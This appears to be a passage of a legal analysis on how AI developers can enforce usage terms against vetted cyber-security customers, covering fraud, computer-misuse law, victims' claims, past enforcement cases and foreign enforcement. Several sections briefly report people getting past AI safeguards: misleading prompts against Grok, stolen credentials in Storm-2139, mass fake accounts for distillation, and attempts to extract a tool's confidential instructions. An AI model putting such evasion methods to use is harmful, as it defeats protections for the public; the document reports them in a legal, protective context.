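If a customer knew that its warranty was false, the developer may have a claim for fraud as well as for breach of contract. The developer would have to prove that the customer lied to get access, and that the developer reasonably relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result. The customer's knowledge is usually the hardest part to prove, and it may depend on internal evidence such as an email in which a manager admits that nobody ran the background checks.

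The California Supreme Court decided a fairly similar case in *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004). Dana supplied helicopter clutches with certificates stating that they met the agreed specification, although it had changed how it made them. Robinson spent about $1.5 million dealing with the faulty parts. Dana argued that this was only a contract dispute, but the court allowed Robinson's fraud claim because Dana had lied in the certificates and exposed Robinson to liability if a helicopter crashed. A customer's knowingly false attestation could similarly expose Anthropic to claims from people the customer attacks.

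Fraud is harder to prove than breach, but it can lead to larger damages. A court can award punitive damages for fraud but not for breach alone, and the manager who knowingly signed the false statement may be personally liable. Anthropic's cap probably wouldn't protect the customer either. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the same court held that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury, though it can for an ordinary breach.

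Suppose the payroll firm had lied about checking the tester's background. The firm would argue that the lie didn't cause the attack, because the grudge came later and a check would have found nothing. Anthropic would reply that it would never have given the firm access had it known there was no check. The firm's argument is decent, and Anthropic might recover little beyond what it spent because of the lie.

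A deceived developer can also *rescind* the contract, which means undoing it as if the parties had never made it. Under California law, the developer must act promptly and offer to return what it received. In the $40 million example, it would have to offer to return the fees and would probably lose the indemnity, because the indemnity is part of the contract. California allows some damages alongside rescission, but a developer would usually do better to keep the contract and sue under it.

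### Computer-misuse claims and *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization and exceeding authorized access. The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made it very difficult for a developer to argue that a customer exceeds its authorized access by breaking the usage policy.

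Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own login to look up a license plate for money, although his department banned personal use of the database. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed into that database whatever his purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. By the same reasoning, an approved tester who asks Mythos for an exploit out of spite probably doesn't violate the CFAA against Anthropic. Breaking into the former employer's payroll system does violate the CFAA, but that claim belongs to the employer.

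The Court left open whether a contract can bar access or only a technical barrier can. Vetted programs are in a better position than public websites because they have named users and separate tiers. For example, a Daybreak Blue customer that hacked into a Red model would be entering an area closed to it.

Continuing to use a system after the developer revokes access can violate the CFAA. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures used Facebook's computers with permission from some Facebook users. The Ninth Circuit held that the company violated the CFAA by continuing after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, although breaking the terms of use alone would not have been enough. The same year, the court upheld the conviction of David Nosal, whose associates used a current employee's login after their former employer had revoked theirs. Both rulings predate *Van Buren* but fit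 its gate comparison fairly well.

A developer that suspends a customer should therefore disable the customer's keys and send a letter stating that the company and its staff no longer have permission. If the tester then logs in through a friend's account at another approved firm, the developer has a CFAA claim that it didn't have before. The developer would normally need to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and a serious investigation would easily cost that much.

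The case is harder when an applicant gets access through an invented company. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held under a related statute that consent obtained by deceit isn't always valid. A developer could argue that it gave access to the invented company, not the person behind it, but whether courts would accept that argument after *Van Buren* is unsettled.

### What victims can claim

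The former employer can sue the tester without relying on the usage agreement, because the tester broke into its system. But the tester is unlikely to have several million dollars. If prosecutors win a conviction, the judge can order restitution, but the tester would still have to find the money. Courts can also restrain a wrongdoer directly. In *Doe Declaration and Exhibits A G* (2026), Doe obtained an emergency protective order after a user made threats.

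The victim would therefore sue the firm as well. Employers are generally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs, but a private act of revenge usually falls outside that. The victim would have a better claim if the firm had been negligent, for example by ignoring an alert or keeping a tester who had already made threats. The usage agreement would be useful evidence, because a firm that promised to control its credentials can't easily say that misuse was unforeseeable.

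A victim would find it much harder to sue on the agreement itself. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court allowed outsiders to enforce a contract only if benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the parties and a lawsuit would fit the contract's objectives. The worker could not sue the payroll company her employer had hired. OpenAI's services agreement states that it has no intended third-party beneficiaries. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such sentence, so a victim could argue that a ban on breaking into computers exists to protect people like them. That argument is reasonable, but the ban protects everyone who owns a computer, and a court would hesitate to let so many people sue. A developer could solve this by giving victims an express right to sue the customer, which would cost the developer very little, but customers would strongly object.

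The developer has more money than the firm, but a victim's claim against it is uncertain. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, unless they have a special relationship with the offender or the victim, or helped create the danger. The victim would argue that Anthropic helped create the danger by reducing the safeguards for the firm. Anthropic would answer that it screened the firm carefully.

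Even if Anthropic owed a duty, the type of loss would matter. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses could not recover in negligence for purely financial losses after a gas leak. A patient injured when a hospital's systems fail would therefore have a better claim than a shop that loses a week's sales. The CFAA doesn't help either, because it excludes claims for negligent software design.

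A victim would have the strongest case against a developer that had already been warned about the user. If the former employer reports the first break-in but Anthropic leaves the account open and the tester attacks again, Anthropic could hardly argue that the second attack was unforeseeable. The logs it keeps to enforce its terms could also be used as evidence against it.

But the victim first has to learn that a model was involved. After suspending or terminating a customer, OpenAI may share information about abusive content if that is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm, so it could warn the former employer. Anthropic's terms have no similar exception, so the former employer would probably need a subpoena before the 30-day retention period ends.

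## Have developers enforced such terms?

Developers have enforced their terms mostly by closing accounts. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley found that no model creator had yet sought money or an injunction for a breach of its terms. At least one has since sued an ordinary user of a public chatbot. But as of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly sued a vetted customer, or publicly removed one from a program for misuse.

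Other technology companies have gone to court. Microsoft has sued people who abused the AI models it hosts, and LinkedIn and WhatsApp have each taken a dispute involving their terms of use to judgment. Those cases give a better idea of what a developer could win and how long it might take.

### Account bans

Anthropic's investigators review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts involved, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

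A developer can ban users for a breach other than the most serious one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers in state-supported programs who used Claude to redesign toxins. Their work could have led to medicines or to weapons, and Anthropic's biology classifier let most of it through. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to establish than a researcher's intent.

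The same approach would work in a vetted program. If Anthropic suspected the payroll firm's tester but couldn't prove an attack, it could look for a shared login or a user who wasn't on the approved team. A developer can often prove a breach of such terms from its own records, even though the terms seem minor next to the ban on unauthorized access.

Developers have shut out some people who never accepted any terms. Anthropic's report also covers criminals who stole an AI key during a series of break-ins and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Disabling the key would stop them from using it even without a contract. If the developer sued for breach, though, the obvious defendant would be the key's owner, who was also a victim.

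Developers can also reverse their own bans. Jane Doe, who is suing OpenAI in San Francisco, alleges that its safety system blocked her ex-boyfriend's account and that an employee then restored it, according to The Decoder. The system had flagged him in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons," Hoodline (2026) reported. Doe, rather than OpenAI, asked a court to keep him off ChatGPT. If her allegations are true, OpenAI had the evidence and the power to act but failed when an employee reviewed the ban.

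### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented mass breach of an AI developer's terms involves *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and its regional restrictions, since the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

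Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same behavior on their own platforms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A company might use this sort of evidence in court, but Anthropic didn't announce a lawsuit.

Instead, it improved its detection of coordinated accounts and shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. It also began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model. It tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. So at least some people had lied to get into programs meant for researchers before the current vetting rules existed.

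By the next day, Anthropic had cut off the access points it knew about and was urging Washington to tighten export controls (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). In June, it wrote to US lawmakers accusing Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*). No suit against any of these companies appears to have followed by early December.

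Nor did the bans keep the companies out. In September, Anthropic reported new campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including all three from February.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total; accused of running a reseller through a shell company |
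| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting this traffic. Even so, the figures give little sign that bans alone worked. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organization so it can act against them together, and it can require users to verify their identity.

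Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, the models it reserved for vetted customers. Vetting probably helped, because a method that needs thousands of disposable accounts doesn't work well when a person has to approve each customer. But the companies could also get much of what they wanted from the public models.

Anthropic had several likely reasons not to sue. A ban on training rival models is the term most vulnerable to copyright preemption, and the companies' main assets are presumably in China. The companies could also have demanded evidence about how Anthropic detects them. Anthropic would have had a stronger claim over the fake accounts, because Judge Alsup let X pursue a similar claim against Bright Data. But a lawsuit would have been slow, and the companies could have kept opening accounts in the meantime.

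### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court for abusing its Azure cloud service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, got in using credentials that belonged to paying customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into those who built tools for abusing AI services, those who adapted and supplied the tools, and those who used them. The output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*.

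The case doesn't strictly contradict Henderson and Lemley, because Microsoft was hosting another company's models. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had violated its Acceptable Use Policy and Code of Conduct, as well as US law. But according to press reports from January 2025, it sued for computer misuse, bypassing copyright locks, trademark violations, racketeering, trespass and interference with contracts, not for breach of contract. That makes sense if the defendants were using other people's credentials, since they may never have accepted Microsoft's terms.

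Microsoft filed the complaint under seal, so the defendants had no warning. By January 10, 2025, about three weeks later, a judge had authorized Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court unsealed the case in mid-January. On February 27, Microsoft filed an amended complaint that named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025).

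Microsoft said that the first filing had also helped it learn more about how the network operated. No final judgment or award of money appears to have followed. That may not matter much to Microsoft, whose main aim was to disrupt the network. It got a useful order within weeks without having to show that anyone had signed a contract.

An AI developer could use the same approach if a thief copied an exploit from the file-transfer researchers and posted it on a website. The thief would have no contract with the developer, but a court might let the developer take over the site if it could show harm to its own systems or reputation. Microsoft was harmed because the group was using its servers, but a developer might not be if the thief only had a copy of the exploit and never accessed the model.

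### xAI's suit against a Grok user

In mid-July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he breached its terms of service by using its chatbot, Grok, to generate child sexual abuse material. xAI says he opened several accounts and used misleading prompts to get past Grok's safeguards. The suit is understood to be the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Reuters more cautiously called it among the earliest of its kind, Quartz (2026) reported.

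The suit shows that a developer will sometimes go to court over responsible-use terms, but it is a weak test of them. Police had already arrested the man in February, so the lawsuit wasn't needed to stop him. xAI also had another reason to sue. It was facing a wave of lawsuits that blame Grok for sexual images made without consent, and in its complaint it called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control," according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The same argument is useful in the cases against xAI. A developer facing claims from victims may want to sue the user even if the user can't pay, because suing supports the developer's argument that the user was responsible.

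A smaller company's dispute is closer to vetted access because it involves the alleged use of false credentials, a risk for any vetted program. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search tool for medical professionals, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had gained access with a medical professional's credentials that weren't its own, then tried to extract the tool's confidential instructions. The claims included breach of OpenEvidence's terms of use, but the case doesn't seem to have produced a ruling on whether those terms were enforceable.

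### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees were likely to quit, then sold the predictions to employers. In May 2017, LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, citing its user agreement and the CFAA. hiQ sued first. That August, a federal judge in San Francisco, Edward Chen, ordered LinkedIn to let hiQ keep collecting public profiles while the case continued.

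The CFAA claim helped LinkedIn very little with public profiles. The Ninth Circuit upheld Chen's order in 2019, and did so again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. It thought the statute probably doesn't cover pages anyone can see without logging in, but at that stage it only had to decide whether hiQ had raised serious questions.

LinkedIn had more success with its contract claim. In November 2022, Chen ruled that the user agreement clearly prohibited hiQ's scraping, and that hiQ had breached the agreement by hiring contractors who used fake accounts to view pages behind LinkedIn's login. But he left part of the scraping claim for trial, because hiQ argued that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and let it continue.

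Any developer that tolerates small breaches risks facing that defense. Suppose Anthropic knows for a year that a testing firm serves clients without approval and does nothing because the firm's work is good. If Anthropic later sues over a client project that went wrong, the firm will say that Anthropic had accepted the arrangement. Contracts often state that a company doesn't give up a term by failing to enforce it, but a warning email sent at the time would be better protection.

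LinkedIn and hiQ settled in December 2022. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction that required it to stop scraping and destroy the data it had collected. It also accepted that LinkedIn could establish liability for the fake accounts under the CFAA, the computer-misuse statute. So the contract covered all of hiQ's conduct, while the CFAA applied only to the pages behind the login. A vetted model is always behind a login, so a developer would be in a better position than LinkedIn was. The judgment was very likely less than LinkedIn's legal fees, and hiQ had largely stopped operating by then.

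### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

NSO Group is an Israeli company that makes the spyware Pegasus and sells it to governments. In October 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO for using WhatsApp to send malware to about 1,400 phones and other devices. WhatsApp claimed breach of its terms of service and violations of the CFAA and California's similar statute. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp on all three claims.

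WhatsApp's terms banned reverse engineering and sending harmful code. NSO argued that WhatsApp hadn't proved that NSO ever agreed to them. Judge Hamilton thought it was common sense that NSO must have obtained the app before reverse-engineering it, and she found that NSO hadn't plausibly explained how it could have done that without accepting the terms. A vetted customer would find this argument even harder to make.

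In May 2025, a jury ordered NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensatory damages and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*. The compensatory damages covered WhatsApp's cost of responding to the attack, and WhatsApp could presumably have claimed them for breach of contract alone. The punitive damages, which WhatsApp couldn't have won for breach of contract alone, depended on the jury's finding that NSO had acted with malice, oppression or fraud in violating California's computer-misuse statute.

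In October 2025, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensatory award, just over $4 million, SecurityWeek reported. She said there had been too few cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to conclude that NSO's conduct was "particularly egregious", according to Scroll.in's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users*. That left WhatsApp with about $4.4 million in total, roughly 90% of it from the computer-misuse claim.

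Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction that forbids NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Courthouse News reported that WhatsApp had asked for a broad order because NSO had repeatedly found ways around its defenses and built Pegasus to be undetectable. Hamilton refused to cover other products of Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, such as Facebook and Instagram, because she didn't have enough evidence of similar harm there. WhatsApp had already won on all three claims, so it is hard to say how much its contract contributed to the injunction.

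The injunction was probably worth more than the money. NSO said the order endangered its business (Knobloch, *US court bans NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp*). The same might be true if a developer sued a penetration-testing firm. If the firm's main asset is a collection of exploits, an order not to use them would cost it more than paying a few hundred thousand dollars in investigation costs.

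WhatsApp also had trouble getting evidence. The court sanctioned NSO for refusing orders to hand over the complete Pegasus code. A developer that sues a customer with zero data retention could have the same problem. A court can punish the customer for withholding its logs, but the developer still may not find out what the customer did.

NSO has appealed the rulings on liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In May 2026, Access Now and ten other organizations supported WhatsApp in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). By then the case was more than six years old, and hiQ's had lasted five and a half. If Anthropic's forecast about rival models is right, a developer that sued a customer today would probably get its final judgment long after the capability had stopped being scarce, so it would have to rely on preliminary orders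 like the one Microsoft obtained.

### Vetted customers and the missing cases

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a vetted access program, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. No participant appears to have publicly lost its place in the program as a result.

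Vetted customers lost access to Mythos 5 in June for reasons unrelated to misuse. A White House directive of June 12 banned foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Anthropic's September report, which covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, is somewhat reassuring. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved a Fable or Mythos model. However, some vetted customers used Opus and Sonnet, and the report includes misuse of both. It also describes only the most notable cases, so a vetted firm that Anthropic quietly removed for careless testing probably wouldn't appear in it.

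Suppose Anthropic had caught the payroll tester. It would suspend the firm, and the firm would fire the tester and perhaps pay for the investigation. Any dispute they couldn't settle would go to arbitration, which is usually private. The firm wouldn't want its clients to know, and Anthropic might not want to advertise that it had approved the firm. No outsider would find out unless the former employer sued or prosecutors brought charges. Even Microsoft's case was secret for its first few weeks.

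The lack of public removals is therefore weak evidence either that developers don't enforce the terms or that customers obey them. OpenAI alone planned to admit so many customers that at least one developer has probably removed someone already. The programs are also so new that a dispute from their first month could easily still be in arbitration.

No court seems to have published a ruling on a vetted program's terms. Such a ruling would be hard to miss, because lawyers would have written about it. The first developer to sue will therefore have to argue from cases about scraping and spyware.

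## Can the terms be enforced abroad or against a government?

A developer can suspend a foreign customer's access as quickly as an American one's, because it usually controls the computers the model runs on. To get money or a court order, the developer needs the help of courts in the country where the customer has assets or keeps its files. If the customer is a government, the developer may not even be able to suspend access.

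### Which law applies?

Under the late November 2026 version of Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer's location determines which company the customer contracts with, which law applies and where disputes are resolved.

| | EEA, Switzerland and UK | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting company | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Anthropic, PBC |
| Governing law | Ireland | California |
| Arbitration | One arbitrator in Dublin, under United Nations (UNCITRAL) rules | One arbitrator in San Francisco, under the rules of JAMS, a private arbitration company |
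| Lawsuits outside arbitration | Irish courts | California courts |

The exception to arbitration for equitable relief, such as an injunction, applies everywhere.

Some of the forecasts for California would be different under Irish law. Copyright preemption is a US doctrine, and the EU's highest court took nearly the opposite view in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). It held that the owner of a database with no copyright or similar protection may still restrict its use by contract. An Irish court would therefore be more likely than a New York court to enforce a ban on training rival models, although the ban could still breach EU competition law. Irish courts also haven't recognized a general duty of good faith in commercial contracts, so a suspended firm would have fewer grounds to challenge its suspension. Liquidated damages would be riskier for the developer, because Irish courts still ask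 whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss.

Using an Irish company also leaves a gap in Anthropic's indemnity. The customer promises to protect "Anthropic and its personnel, successors, and assigns", and for a European customer "Anthropic" means the Irish company. Victims of a serious attack would more likely sue the American parent, which the indemnity doesn't mention. OpenAI's cyber addendum avoids this problem by also protecting OpenAI's affiliates.

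OpenAI similarly had customers in the EEA and Switzerland contract with OpenAI Ireland under its *Business terms* (2023). According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms require binding arbitration (*OpenAI Business Terms*) and specify California law and San Francisco courts (*Governing Law and Jurisdiction*). Google's standard cloud terms have long sent most disputes to California courts, but they require arbitration for customers in parts of Asia and Latin America, probably because California judgments are harder to enforce there.

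### A claim against a firm in Munich

Suppose the payroll firm is based in Munich and pays €300,000 a year. Anthropic suspends it the same day and spends €200,000 investigating. Anthropic Ireland has to be the claimant, and it needs to show that the loss is its own. If the parent's staff in San Francisco did the investigating, the Irish company should be able to produce an invoice for their work.

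Anthropic Ireland can send the dispute notice by email. If the two sides haven't settled after 45 days, Anthropic Ireland can demand arbitration. It should send that demand on paper, because its terms don't allow electronic delivery. The firm then has 30 days to respond under the UNCITRAL rules. If the sides can't agree on an arbitrator, the president of the Law Society of Ireland chooses one.

The firm can't stop the case by ignoring it, because the arbitrator may decide on the available evidence. Anthropic should keep proof that it delivered notice, though, since lack of proper notice is one of the few defenses the firm could raise later.

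Suppose the arbitrator awards the full €200,000 after a year and the firm doesn't pay. Anthropic can ask a German court to declare the award enforceable, then seize money in the firm's bank accounts or payments owed by the firm's clients. If the firm has moved its money to Austria, Anthropic must apply again there. If the firm is insolvent, Anthropic must share what is left with the other creditors. The losing side normally pays the costs of a UNCITRAL arbitration, but only if it has the money. For a claim this small, Anthropic might reasonably decide that suspension was enough.

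### Awards and judgments

The German court would enforce the award under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member countries, including the US, the UK, Ireland, Germany and China. A court may refuse a foreign award only on a short list of grounds, which does not include the arbitrator misreading the contract. The main ones are an invalid arbitration agreement, an unfair procedure, an award that goes beyond what the parties agreed to arbitrate, and a conflict with public policy.

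The US has no comparable treaty in force for court judgments. It signed the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention in 2022 but had not ratified it by 2025, so each country applies its own rules to a US judgment.

| Country | Arbitral award | US money judgment |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Courts enforce it under the Arbitration Act 1996 | The developer must bring a new claim based on the judgment |
| Germany | A higher regional court declares it enforceable | Courts check jurisdiction, notice, reciprocity and public policy |
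| China | An intermediate court enforces it, and needs approval from higher courts to refuse | Courts decide case by case, mainly on reciprocity |

*SAS Institute v World Programming* shows how a US judgment over software terms can be refused enforcement in England. World Programming, a British company, bought licenses for SAS's statistical software, studied how it worked and built a rival product. A federal jury in North Carolina found that it had broken the license and committed fraud, and the court tripled the damages to about $79 million. In 2018, the English High Court refused to enforce the judgment because English courts had already decided the license dispute in World Programming's favor and a UK statute bars enforcement of judgments that multiply damages. The court also relied on an EU rule that lets licensees study how a program works. SAS then pursued money that American customers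 owed World Programming. A developer could likewise pursue money that US clients owe a foreign testing firm.

Germany objects to punitive damages. In 1992, its Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensatory part of a California judgment but not the $400,000 in punitive damages. So a fraud claim may be worth little more than a contract claim if the developer has to collect abroad. Most of WhatsApp's award against NSO is punitive and has the same weakness.

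China is probably the hardest of the three. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017 and other Chinese courts have since enforced US judgments, but a developer can't count on it. An arbitration award should in theory be easier to enforce, but the Convention requires a written arbitration agreement with the party that has to pay. After the distillation campaigns, for instance, Anthropic would have had to convince a Chinese court that the company behind thousands of fake accounts had agreed to arbitrate. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval, which would make it hard to get evidence from them.

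### Why urgent injunctions travel badly

Anthropic can usually wait a year to recover money, but not to get an exploit deleted from a shared drive. If the Munich firm refuses to delete one, Anthropic can seek an order in four places, each with drawbacks.

An arbitrator can order interim measures, but it may take a month or two to appoint one. The JAMS rules provide for an emergency arbitrator and the UNCITRAL rules don't, so Anthropic may be able to act faster against a customer in Singapore than against one in Munich. Even then, some national courts don't treat an interim order as an "award" that the New York Convention requires them to enforce.

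A California judge can issue an emergency order within days, but German courts generally won't enforce such orders from outside the EU. The Hague Judgments Convention excludes interim measures, so US ratification wouldn't change this. The order would still worry a firm with American clients, staff or bank accounts, since the judge can punish contempt by seizing its US assets.

An Irish court order might be easier to enforce in Germany. EU countries enforce each other's judgments almost automatically, including interim orders if the court that made them has jurisdiction over the substance of the case. In *Van Uden* (1998), however, the EU's highest court held that no court has such jurisdiction once the parties have validly agreed to arbitrate. The Munich firm would argue that the Irish order therefore can't be enforced outside Ireland. Anthropic would reply that its terms exclude equitable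 relief from the arbitration agreement and give Irish courts jurisdiction over every case that doesn't have to go to arbitration. Anthropic seems to have the better argument, but making it could take weeks, and the exploit would stay on the drive in the meantime.

The quickest route is probably a German court, which can order interim measures despite an arbitration agreement and can enforce its own order. Anthropic's terms complicate this by sending lawsuits outside arbitration "exclusively" to Irish courts. The exception for equitable relief overrides only the section on disputes, not the clause on Irish courts. A German court would probably still help, because EU law lets courts grant provisional measures when another country's courts have the main case. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence letting either side seek urgent orders wherever the data or the defendant is.

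### Local rules that override the terms

Germany regulates standard contract terms more strictly than most countries, even between businesses. Under section 307 of its Civil Code, a standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, and German courts usually object to terms that make a business liable without fault. OpenAI's cyber addendum makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials and requires an indemnity without mentioning fault. A German court could strike out both terms if a thief used a stolen key despite the customer's care. The court would normally remove the whole clause rather than narrow it to a fair version, so OpenAI might lose the indemnity even for deliberate misuse.

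Germany's controls on standard terms matter only if German law governs the contract. EU rules let businesses choose the law of another country, and an Irish or American supplier makes the contract international enough for that choice to hold. Most German lawyers don't think the controls override that choice in contracts between businesses. The risk from the controls is greater if a German company buys through a German reseller under German law.

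The EU Data Act still applies if the parties choose Irish law, because Ireland is in the EU. Since September 2025, Article 13 has made some unfair terms about data unenforceable if one business imposes them on another. It covers terms on access to data and its use, and on liability for breaking data-related obligations. That may include Anthropic's right to keep and review prompts for 30 days, though not a ban on break-ins. The Act presumes a term unfair if it lets one side use the other's data in a way that significantly harms the other's legitimate interests.

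A testing firm would say that its prompts reveal its clients' unpatched flaws. Anthropic would point to the short retention period, the restricted review and the safety purpose. It also has a simpler defense if the firm accepted the terms without asking for a change. The firm then can't use Article 13, because a term counts as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and couldn't influence it.

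Data-protection law affects monitoring more directly. If prompts contain personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally lets a service provider process them only on the customer's instructions. That is presumably why Google's addendum has the customer instruct Google to store the customer's prompts. A developer that reads prompts for its own purposes needs its own legal basis. Preventing serious crime should usually suffice, but the developer still has to limit what it keeps and tell people about it. In Germany, a works council also has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behavior, so a Munich firm may need its works council's agreement before it can give Anthropic logs that show what each tester did.

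Background checks are harder to reconcile with European law. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the use of criminal records, and German employers can generally ask only about convictions relevant to the job. A US firm might search every tester's full record, while a German firm might be allowed to ask only about computer crime and fraud. Both could probably give Anthropic the same attestation, even though their checks covered different things.

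### When the customer is a foreign government

Governments traditionally can't be sued in other countries' courts without their consent, a rule called *sovereign immunity*. Most countries, including China since January 2024, now make an exception for commercial activity.

In the US, a foreign government can be sued over commercial activity, which means the kind of thing a private business could do, whatever the government's reasons for doing it. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that issuing bonds was commercial even though Argentina did it to stabilize its currency. By the same reasoning, a foreign defense ministry that buys access to a model is acting commercially, and the developer should be able to sue if the ministry doesn't pay or shares its logins with outsiders. A government can also lose its immunity by agreeing to arbitrate.

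If the ministry used the model to spy on a neighboring country, it would claim immunity on the ground that espionage is a sovereign act. The developer should therefore base its claim on the breach of the agreement rather than the hacking. A private contractor would have a weaker claim to immunity. NSO argued that it was immune because it worked for governments, and that argument failed.

A party that wins a case against a foreign government may still be unable to collect. US law generally lets creditors seize only property that a foreign state uses for commercial activity in the US, and it protects military property. Collection can also be slow. In 2005, Devas, an Indian company, agreed to lease satellite capacity from Antrix, which the Indian government owns. India canceled the deal in 2011, saying that it needed the radio frequencies for security and other public purposes. Arbitrators awarded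 Devas $562.5 million in 2015. In 2025, the US Supreme Court removed one obstacle to enforcement but sent the case back to a lower court to consider others.

Injunctions are even harder to get. Under the UK's State Immunity Act, a court can't issue an injunction against a foreign state unless the state has agreed in writing. A developer that wants a court to be able to order a foreign ministry to delete exploits should therefore get written consent to injunctions before it grants access.

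### When the customer is a US agency

A developer can sue a US agency for breach of contract, but it normally has to take its claim to the agency's contracting officer first. It can then go to a special board or the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order the agency to keep its promises.

An agency also can't promise an unlimited indemnity, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. A standard federal contract clause makes such a promise unenforceable if it appears in a vendor's terms. Many US states have similar limits. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has a standard clause for commercial software that requires a supplier to keep providing the software while it pursues a claim that an agency has broken the license. This would prevent a developer from suspending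 access, which is its most useful remedy. The clause may explain why OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers doesn't list breach as a ground for suspension.

OpenAI's cyber addendum excuses a government customer from the indemnity if the law prohibits the customer from agreeing to one. The exception doesn't clearly extend to the next sentence, which removes the limits on the customer's liability. Under a literal reading, such an agency wouldn't have to cover claims by outsiders but could owe OpenAI an unlimited amount for OpenAI's own losses. The agency would argue that the exception covers the whole clause.

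Under the additional terms for OpenAI's government version of the program, approved users may do only lawful defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government system or protected infrastructure. Contractors may use it only for that work, not for their own security or their products. The terms also ban offensive operations, malware deployment and phishing, without the ordinary addendum's exemption for authorized testing. An agency that used the model to write a fake phishing email for its own staff would therefore apparently be in breach, although a bank may do this under the ordinary addendum. A police force that used the model to hack a suspect's phone under a warrant would apparently also be in breach, because the work would be lawful but offensive.

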